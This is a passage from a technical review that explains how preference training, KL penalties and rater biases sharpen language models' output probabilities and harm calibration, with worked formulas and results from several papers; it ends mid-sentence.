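$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}.$$

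GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this formula to show how strongly a small β magnifies differences in reward. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies them by about 2.7.

The bonus for sounding sure in the worked example on signaling was also 0.1, which corresponded to raters choosing the sure wording 52.5% of the time. With that bonus, if the reference model words half its answers confidently, the optimal policy does so 73% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.01. A slight rater preference for confident wording can therefore produce a model that almost never hedges, but only if the KL penalty is weak.

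When two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference odds between them at any β. In the earlier prime number example, the optimal policy with a very small β removes the wrong answer but keeps the odds of 2.5 to 1 between the correct ones.

Real training can miss this optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Under ordinary training with several values of β, all but one run ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. That preference might explain those runs, but not the ones that settled on 2, because the optimal policy can never make 2 more likely than 1 when their rewards are equal. The training dynamics described in the previous section must have made those runs miss the optimum.

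### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of raters' choices, treats the difference in reward between two responses as the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. The reward gap is therefore $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$, and the optimal policy's odds of A over B are the reference odds times $1.5^{1/\beta}$. The table gives A's share of the optimal policy's total probability for the two responses.

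| Reference model's share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

With an even reference and β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' 60%. At β = 0.1 it writes A 98% of the time. This is preference collapse, in which the policy favors the majority's choice more strongly than the raters' proportions warrant. The reference can also distort the result in the other direction. In the top row, at β = 1, the policy mostly writes the response that the majority rejected.

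Preference collapse can produce overconfidence even when raters have no preference for confident language. Suppose that, on a set of factual questions with two possible answers, 60% of raters favor one answer and that answer is right 60% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, the policy's sampling confidence is 60%, which is calibrated. At β = 0.1, its sampling confidence is 98%, but its most common answer is still right 60% of the time.

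Bayes' rule helps explain what went wrong, because the optimal policy has the same form. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Here the reference model is the prior and the raters' preference is the evidence. At β = 0.1, a preference of 1.5 to 1 has the same effect as ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength. At β = 1, the policy would be calibrated if the reference model's probabilities were calibrated and the raters' odds correctly measured evidence that the reference model lacked, but neither condition is likely to hold exactly.

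Rescaling every reward has the same effect as changing β, so β = 1 reproduces the raters' proportions only when rewards are measured in log odds.

The reward model can also learn the 60–40 split only if its training data preserve it. Suppose a developer asks ten people about each pair but keeps only the majority's choice. If a share $s$ of the labels favors A, the usual training loss for a reward gap $g$ is

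$$-s\log\sigma(g)-(1-s)\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at $g=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. With every vote included, $s$ is 0.6 and the best gap is 0.405. With only majority labels, $s$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap depends mainly on when training stops. The raters' doubt has then disappeared before the policy receives any reward.

Collecting one vote per pair is less damaging, because the minority's preferences still appear in 40% of similar pairs. But a reward model that memorizes individual pairs will overstate the majority's preference. DPO has the same weakness. In its loss, β times the change in log odds relative to the reference replaces $g$, so a pair labeled only one way keeps pushing up the odds of the preferred response for any β.

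### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse". They focused mainly on the reference model. If it gives one of two responses almost no probability, the policy will too, even when many raters prefer that response. They showed that this happens even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, and that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not prevent it. They discussed the effect of a small β more briefly, noting that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%.

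They then asked which penalty would make the policy match the raters' proportions, so that $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. Suppose training maximizes the average of $r+R(\pi)$, where $R$ is an unknown function of the response's probability. At the optimum, $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. Matching requires $r=\log\pi$ plus a constant, so

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\bigl[\pi R(\pi)\bigr]=-\log\pi+\text{constant}.$$

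Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives $R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+C_2/\pi$. The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add the same constant to every policy's objective, so we can drop them. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy. The matching regularizer is therefore an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference that gives every response the same probability.

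Such a reference suits language poorly, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the pure version, it failed to produce natural text. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses with reasonably high probability under the reference model, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest. Their measure of the mismatch, the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of responses, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

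These experiments provide little evidence about the jump from 60% to 98%. Xiao and colleagues treated $r/\beta$ as the reward to be matched, so a smaller β sharpened the target as well as the policy. They reduced the influence of the reference model, which gave most pairs of responses extremely lopsided odds. They acknowledge that some of that imbalance may just reflect length. If each additional token has a probability of one half, ten more tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely, whatever opinion it expresses.

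Matching is a remedy for preference collapse, but it can leave a model more certain than the standard penalty does. In all 18 settings tested, the matched model had lower entropy than the corresponding model with the standard penalty, meaning its outputs were more concentrated. For Llama at β = 1, for example, the best-matched version had an entropy of 0.79, against 1.05 for standard RLHF.

Discarding the reference model can harm calibration on factual questions. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% as the capital of Australia, while raters who don't know the answer split evenly between Canberra and Sydney. The matching regularizer replaces the 90% with 50%, whereas the standard penalty keeps it. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer, where the reference model's preference more plausibly reflects bias than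 knowledge.

### From preferences to multiple-choice answers

In a follow-up paper, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) connect preference collapse with miscalibration on exam questions. They argue that a model trained to favor one of two responses learns to do the same on multiple-choice questions, putting nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

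The researchers tested four open models, three aligned with DPO and one, according to the paper, with RLHF. To repair calibration, they used supervised training on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions, which they called calibration-aware fine-tuning. They measured the ECE of token confidence on new questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

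| Model | ECE before / after | Accuracy before / after | ARC-Challenge ECE before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 14.22% / 3.79% | 43.4% / 44.8% | 8.52% / 3.31% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.55% / 5.44% | 62.1% / 66.1% | 13.25% / 2.25% |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.53% / 2.39% | 62.3% / 64.1% | 12.12% / 6.88% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.10% / 6.51% | 63.3% / 65.1% | 13.18% / 4.24% |

ECE fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%. Accuracy on the same questions rose by at most 4 percentage points, far too little to explain the improvement, so the models' confidence must have fallen. The models also ranked responses in a preference dataset about as well as before, so satisfying the raters apparently did not require overconfidence on exam questions.

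But the fix's success doesn't prove that the proposed cause of the overconfidence is correct. The researchers didn't change β, the reference model or the preference data. They trained the finished model on correct answers using the negative log probability, a proper scoring rule. That training should reduce overconfidence whether it came from raters who liked a confident tone, unsuitable examples in supervised fine-tuning, the optimizer sharpening all outputs, or something else. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number without training the model on preferences, also reduced ECE to between 5.98% and 11.26%.

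The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Raters compare whole responses, and the formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately, so it does not predict how the probabilities of the letters A to D will change on questions that were not in training. Training on preferences could plausibly change those probabilities, since the same parameters produce both the responses and the letters, but Xiao and colleagues inferred this effect from the overconfidence they wanted to explain. They also chose these models for their poor calibration. The official release of Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration in their tests, so the problem may depend on how a developer carries out post-training.

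Evidence about when the change occurs would support the diagnosis better than a repair would. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers with only one meaning, so sampling confidence on those questions would be 100%. The difference between supervised fine-tuning and DPO suggests that the preference stage is responsible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the raters' preferences from that of the form of the loss, because both enter training at that stage.

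A direct test would be to train the same starting model on the same comparisons with several values of β, then measure confidence and accuracy on questions outside the training set. If preference collapse is the cause, overconfidence should increase as β falls, even when the compared responses do not differ in tone.

### Does the penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Several results suggest that the KL penalty can help preserve diversity, although the title of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues could be read as a claim that it destroys diversity. In that paper's simulations, a stronger penalty spread the policy over more of the high-reward responses. In the 2024 experiments on Llama 2 7B with standard RLHF, entropy rose from 0.92 to 1.05 as β increased from 0.1 to 1, although OPT-1.3B showed no such trend. In the long training run described in the previous section, NVIDIA used a small KL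 penalty as one of its measures against entropy collapse.

The disagreement is mostly about which model to compare the policy with. A policy trained with a weak penalty can be more diverse than one trained with no penalty, but much less diverse than the reference model. The table applies the odds formula to two good responses.

| Difference in reward | Reference odds | β | Odds in the optimal policy |
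|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 | any | 1 to 1 |
| None | 15 to 1 | any | 15 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument concerns the first and last rows. In the first row, a learned reward model gives the responses slightly different scores and β is tiny. In the last, an automatic grader gives equal scores, but the reference model already makes one response much more likely, and the penalty preserves that imbalance. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* limits the claim to common settings, where the optimal policy tends to concentrate on a single region of high reward.

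When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, only a narrow range of β keeps both common. In one simulation with two good responses, the first had a reward of 0.75 and the second a reward of 1, but the reference model gave the first about 6.7 times the probability of the second. The formula predicts that the trained policy will give them equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the policy favored the first response at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

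Swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty is not a general cure, although some researchers blame the penalty's direction. The usual form, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is commonly thought to fit one peak of a distribution, and the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that this intuition comes from simple distributions that cannot fit several peaks at once. A flexible policy can fit several peaks under either penalty if its target has them, and both penalties preserve the reference odds between equally rewarded responses.

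Resetting the reference model, as NVIDIA did, also changes what the penalty preserves. If each round of training reached its optimum and the result became the next reference, $n$ rounds with the same reward would give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{nr/\beta}$. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same target as one round at β = 0.01. Each round might keep the policy close to that round's reference, but the policy could still end up far from the original model.

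GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. Their method picks the good response $z$ that the reference model considers most likely, and gives every response $y$ above a quality threshold the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\bigl[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\bigr].$$

The last term cancels the reference model's preferences, so all good responses become equally likely in the optimal policy. On the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both almost equally often. This restores variety where several answers are right, but it does not calibrate the model. If two conflicting factual answers both scored above the threshold, they would get the same probability, even if the evidence favored one by nine to one.

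The combination of a learned reward model and a very small β is the most worrying for calibration. The policy then puts nearly all its probability on the answer the reward model scores highest, even if that answer's lead is small. If the reward model ranks the correct answer first on 75% of questions, the optimal policy has a sampling confidence of almost 100% but an accuracy of 75%. In automatically graded training, the highest-scoring answer to a training question is correct, so near-certainty on those questions is justified. Overconfidence would have to arise on other questions, which the formula does not cover.

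### A preference for familiar text

Raters can also sharpen a policy by preferring familiar writing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They base it on psychological research showing that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Since a base model gives typical text a high probability, they write the reward as

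$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally useful responses, the policy's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and rescaled. Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and raters cannot tell which is right. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 1.5, the exponent is 2.5 and the split becomes 73% to 27%. If the reference model was calibrated at 60%, the policy would be overconfident by 13 percentage points. On single-token answers, sampling from the policy at a temperature of 2.5 would exactly undo this change.

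The effect requires both raters and optimization. If raters have no typicality bias, α is zero and the exponent is 1. A very strong KL penalty also leaves the bias with little effect, because it brings α/β close to zero. Typicality bias makes the reward favor responses to which the model already gives a high probability, so the effect is not purely an artifact of optimization. It is not a rater incentive in the usual sense either, because raters do not reward sounding sure. A familiar hedge could even become more common if the reference model often used it.

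*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the response with the higher probability under a base model more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. On four preference datasets, including one labeled by GPT-4, five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response about 52% to 62% of the time.

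Equally correct responses can still differ in quality. Clear, well-organized writing may be both more probable under a base model and more helpful, so part of α may measure a reasonable preference. Better-informed raters might not remove the rest, because the bias appeared even among responses that the raters considered equally correct.

The size of the effect on a policy is also uncertain, because the estimates use the average log probability per token while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. If α were 0.57 in the formula, the exponent at β = 0.1 would be 6.7, enough to turn a 60–40 split into 94–6. But for responses of 200 tokens, an effect of 0.57 per unit of average log probability is only about 0.003 per unit of total log probability. The exponent is then 1.03 at β = 0.1, which is almost no sharpening, and 3.9 at β = 0.001. The evidence for a bias toward familiar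 text is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of collapse.

The paper's remedy is to change the prompt so that the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models can describe a distribution accurately but fail to reproduce it when they answer one request at a time. This resembles the gap that Tian and colleagues found between sampling and stated confidence.

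## When output probabilities stop being forecasts

Raters, reward models and optimizers can all push a model's probabilities toward extremes. Pretraining counters this by scoring the probabilities as predictions, so the loss rises when they drift from the true frequencies. Most post-training after the supervised stage doesn't score them this way, which removes the main reason to read them as forecasts.

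### Forecasts and choices

Suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart, each with possible answers A and B, and A is right on 60% of them. The model gives A a probability of $q$. Its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, is

$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.6$. If training instead samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 when it is right, the average reward is

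$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$.

| Probability of A | Average log loss | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 58% |
| 1 | infinite | 60% |

If a model forecasts a 60% chance that answer A is correct and a 40% chance that B is, and these forecasts are accurate, sampling answers at those rates makes it right 52% of the time, because it gives the less likely answer in 40% of cases. Always answering A raises accuracy to 60%. The model's sampling confidence in A then rises from 60% to 100%, although it has learned nothing more about which answer is correct.

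With $q=\sigma(z)$, as in the section on signaling, training on log loss moves $z$ at the rate $0.6-q$, which is zero when $q$ reaches the true frequency of 0.6 and negative above it, so $q$ settles at 0.6. Training on the reward moves $z$ at the rate $q(1-q)\Delta$, here with $\Delta=0.2$. This rate is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so $q$ keeps rising toward 1.

If developers used any proper scoring rule as the training loss, $q$ would settle at 0.6. The reward keeps pushing $q$ higher because it depends on the sampled answer, not on the probability behind it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) points out that rewards for language models generally attach to single outputs. The problem is therefore the same whether the reward comes from a reward model or an automatic grader. A KL penalty can keep $q$ below 1, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would still raise a reference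 model's calibrated 60% to 92%.

Supervised fine-tuning still uses log loss but may change what the model forecasts. If writers who are 60% sure of A always write "A", the best forecast of their text gives A a probability of 100%. A model that learns this forecast is calibrated about what the writers will say but overconfident about whether they are right.

### Overconfidence or a misreading?

Wagner and Abend argue that researchers misread a model's output probabilities when they call them overconfident. Someone predicting tosses of a coin biased toward heads should say "heads" every time, but this doesn't mean she thinks tails is impossible. In their view, a model trained to give good responses predicts in the same way. Its output probabilities describe what it will say, and comparing them with its accuracy is a "category error". They count the frequent findings of overconfidence in instruction-tuned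 models as evidence for this account, since a model that chooses its best guess should give that guess more often than the guess is right.

They recommend asking the model to write down the probability. Accuracy and honesty then stop conflicting, because "60%" is the most accurate answer to a question about the probability of A. They also doubt that anyone should want a model to sample its answers from a spread of views. If 10% of people think the Earth is flat, a model that reproduced public opinion this way would say the Earth is flat a tenth of the time when asked.

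When a model's samples collapse to one answer, that doesn't show that the model holds a mistaken belief. But a model with 100% sampling confidence and 60% accuracy is overconfident on that measure, whatever its training objective was. The collapse also does practical harm, because some methods for detecting errors rely on disagreement between repeated samples and miss any wrong answer that the model gives every time.

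A model doesn't always have to put nearly all its probability on one answer to choose well. With short answers, a developer can keep the model's 60–40 forecast and have software pick the likelier answer, which gives the same 60% accuracy as training the model to choose it. This is harder for long responses, because the most probable string of words may not express the most probable answer. In that case, training the model to choose may be worth losing the forecast.

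The argument also doesn't justify overconfident statements. A model that writes "99% sure" about answers that are right 60% of the time is making a wrong forecast, however its output probabilities are interpreted.

### Why predicting text can calibrate meanings

Post-training can only destroy a forecast if the pretrained model already made one. This would be surprising for free-text answers, because log loss scores tokens rather than meanings, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how pretraining could still produce calibrated sampling confidence. They group a model's possible responses by meaning and treat the probability of the largest group as its confidence.

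Suppose that on questions where this confidence is 70%, the largest group contains the right answer only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every response in the group by 0.64, then rescaling, would lower the confidence to 60% and reduce the average log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. So when confidence and accuracy differ systematically, a simple change could improve the model's predictions of text. Nakkiran and colleagues proved more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its loss.

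The next step is to assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible because developers watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, which developers often keep training to improve accuracy after the loss on new data starts to rise. Some of those classifiers are badly overconfident, even though their training involved no raters or rewards.

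A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token, before the answer appears. This requires it to predict how its own answers will divide among the possible meanings, but not which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this adjustment needs only a small additional computation if these predictions are available throughout the response.

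The theory leads to three predictions:

- Base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately.
- Post-training with a reward or with DPO can break calibration, because those methods don't minimize a proper loss.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, can break calibration even in a base model, because the model often cannot predict its final answer before working through the steps.

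### What 650 evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt included five worked examples in one of three styles: a short answer, a full sentence or a chain of thought. The team sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and computed a smoothed ECE.

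| Model and style of answer | Calibration predicted? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Yes | Calibrated in nearly all cases |
| Base, chain of thought on math | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, short answer or sentence | No | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought on math | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered immediately, larger and more accurate ones were no better calibrated than small ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, so the relationship between size and calibration apparently depends on how calibration is measured.

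To test the condition itself, the team also trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly when the models used chain of thought and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the theory more strongly than the table alone, because it links calibration to the proposed mechanism.

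To find which stage of post-training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This result fits the theory, but like the previous section's comparison of supervised fine-tuning with DPO, it cannot separate the effect of the preference data from that of the loss.

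In other models, the change begins earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports a test in which models had to draw from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. The error was the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. For OLMo 2, it was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Supervised fine-tuning added about as much error as DPO, and RLVR, which uses no raters, added a little more. The instruction-tuned version of a later Mistral 7B, which its developer describes as trained without RLHF, had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model.

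Drawing random letters on request is a different skill from being calibrated about facts, so these results don't contradict the Mistral comparison. They suggest that training with log loss preserves a distribution only if the training examples contain it. Instruction tuning raised Qwen2.5's sampling error to 0.540, evidently not just because it added more training, since further pretraining the same base model on code left the error about the same (0.168 against 0.203).

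Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training, but it does not predict overconfidence either. When no loss keeps the probabilities calibrated, something must still make them overconfident. The possible causes are a reward for sounding sure, the maximization of reward itself, and the noise and clipping that lower entropy during training. The end of predictive scoring is therefore better understood as a condition that allows these causes to operate than as an alternative to them.

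The chain-of-thought results confirm that a model can lose calibration without becoming overconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer, and the other 20 make different mistakes that lead to many different wrong answers. The most common answer has a sampling confidence of 60%. If the same pattern holds on every problem, this answer is always right, so the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always correct but often had only a weak lead. The model is underconfident only when judged by its most common answer. A user who reads one randomly chosen chain gets the right answer 60% of the time, which matches the sampling confidence.

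### What one temperature can undo

After post-training distorts a model's forecasts, they may still be recoverable from its probabilities. The most encouraging evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired an RLHF policy's calibration on three evaluations. They also reported that RLHF policies had gender-bias scores very similar to those of a basic language model at a lower temperature. Both results are consistent with RLHF having uniformly sharpened the base model's distribution. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could repair.

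Applying a single temperature restores the original probabilities exactly if post-training raised them all to the same power and rescaled them. It fails if post-training instead multiplied the odds of favored answers by a fixed factor, as a constant reward bonus does under a KL penalty. The table compares a power of 2.5 with a factor of 8 in favor of A. It shows the probability of A on three two-option questions, before and after correcting with a temperature of 2.5.

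| Base model | After uniform sharpening | Corrected | After a bonus for A | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 80% | 97% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | 60% | 92% | 73% |
| 40% | 27% | 40% | 84% | 66% |

The correction restores all three forecasts after uniform sharpening, but only one after the bonus. Restoring the forecast for the middle question would require a temperature of about 6. No temperature can restore the last, because the bonus put A ahead of B and changing the temperature never changes the order of the answers. If the bonus reflected real evidence for A, the new order might be an improvement, and returning to the base model's forecast would be a mistake.

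A successful correction also doesn't show that the model retained everything it needed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes the temperature fitted to labeled data from the temperature users set to vary a model's writing. Calibration uses the fitted temperature, so the overall level of confidence comes from the labels. Only the differences in confidence between questions have to come from the model, and it can reach a perfect ECE without those differences, as model B does in the first section's table.

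### Corrections for individual tokens

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a single temperature did little to improve the calibration of Llama 2 7B Chat. Their method uses a small network to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's internal state. All candidates for a token share one temperature, so the most likely candidate never changes and accuracy stays the same. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence.

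| Test questions | No correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

Xie and colleagues fitted the temperatures on general conversations, where few tokens carry an answer or a fact, so a single temperature mostly suited the surrounding words. It might have done better if they had fitted it on exam answers. The result therefore may not show that post-training distorted different tokens to different degrees, and it does not contradict the success of a temperature of 2.5 in 2022. For the larger Llama 2 13B Chat, a single temperature lowered the error on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.065, almost matching the adaptive method's 0.061.

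Much of the improvement also came from a different loss. With ordinary log loss, adaptive temperatures reduced the MMLU error only to 0.226. The version that reached 0.125 rewards probability on the right token when the model's top choice is right, and a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary when it is wrong. If a group of predictions has accuracy $a$, $V$ is the vocabulary size and the two parts have equal weight, the expected loss is proportional to

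$$-a\log q_{\text{top}}-\frac{1-a}{V}\sum_{i}\log q_i .$$

If the method could set every probability freely, the loss would be lowest at $q_{\text{top}}=a+(1-a)/V$, which is almost exactly the accuracy. Minimizing the loss therefore directly pushes the top choice toward calibration, whatever made it overconfident.

Sometimes the distortion is too large for any practical temperature to correct. In the tests of sampling from stated distributions, the gap between the top two tokens of OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes reached 14 nats or more. A gap of 14 nats means odds of about 1.2 million to one. Restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. A temperature of 17 would also ruin free text. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant tokens each lie 30 nats below the top one. At a temperature of 1 their combined probability is negligible, but at 17 they would together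 outweigh the top token by about 17,000 to one. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the experimenter can ignore every token except the listed options.

### Why rescaling cannot identify the cause

The success of a single temperature shows that post-training preserved the order and relative spacing of the model's probabilities, at least on the questions tested, but it does not show what sharpened them. If raters prefer familiar text, training on their ratings can raise a reference model's probabilities to the power 2.5, as the formula for typicality bias showed. An optimizer that sharpened all outputs equally could produce the same policy even if raters had no such preference. Because the resulting probabilities would be identical, no test of the finished model could distinguish these causes.

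Failure doesn't identify the cause either. The bonus in the table might come from raters, an error in the reward model or an automatic grader. Raters might also favor confidence more strongly in medicine than in trivia, or an optimizer might sharpen probabilities more on the topics that appear most often in training. Either would require different temperatures for different questions. Zhou and colleagues' finding that a higher temperature did not restore hedges has the same limitation.

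A model trained without raters can need an even more drastic correction than Kadavath and colleagues' policy did. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports fitting a temperature to the stated confidence of an RLVR model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The method treats a stated confidence $s$ as a two-way split between "correct" and "incorrect" and replaces it with

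$$\frac{s^{1/T}}{s^{1/T}+(1-s)^{1/T}}.$$

The best-fitting temperature was about 47.9, which turns a stated 99% into 52%. It is this high partly because of the formula, since a stated 100% has infinite odds and even a capped value takes a very high temperature to bring down. A high fitted temperature doesn't show that raters caused the overconfidence. The correction also leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it doesn't improve a user's choice of which ones to discard.

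### Training models to output distributions

Developers can also train a model to produce distributions again. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with varied outputs, such as different people's survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. They put many examples of one task in a single sequence, in random order, and trained base models to predict each output with the usual log loss. Since the next output is uncertain, a model minimizes its expected loss by assigning each possible output a probability that matches how often it occurs. They trained for only one pass because repeated passes could make the model memorize particular outputs.

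The table shows the ECE of token confidence, averaged over five multiple-choice tasks that the models had not trained on. Most of the tasks involved predicting a person's choices from their earlier ones.

| Model | Base | Developer's post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.039 | 0.218 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.035 | 0.183 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

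Unlike Gemma and Qwen, Llama did not become worse calibrated on average on these tasks after its developer's post-training. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably calibrated on exam questions. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not have to damage calibration as it did in Gemma and Qwen.

Spectrum Tuning also brought models closer to known distributions of human answers and random draws. It did better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. Its advantage in generating varied valid outputs held across temperatures from 0.5 to 10, so raising the temperature of an ordinary assistant was not a substitute.

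In two control experiments, Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between a model's answers and the target distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Base models averaged 0.083 and the developers' post-trained versions 0.228. Spectrum Tuning reduced the distance to 0.069 whether it started from the post-trained versions or from base models. The loss in post-training was therefore reversible, although the models may have relearned how to match distributions instead of recovering a hidden ability.

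The other control used the same method but different data. Base models trained on a small set of tasks that test knowledge and ability ended at 0.111, compared with 0.086 for those trained on the same amount of Spectrum data. Both runs used log loss and neither used a reward. Training on examples with one right answer can therefore make a model worse at matching distributions before any rater or reinforcement learning is involved.

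Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, proved a limit on how far a well-trained model's variety can be from its target. They use the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. It is 0.52 for a 60–40 split and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. For a target distribution $p$ and a model $q$,

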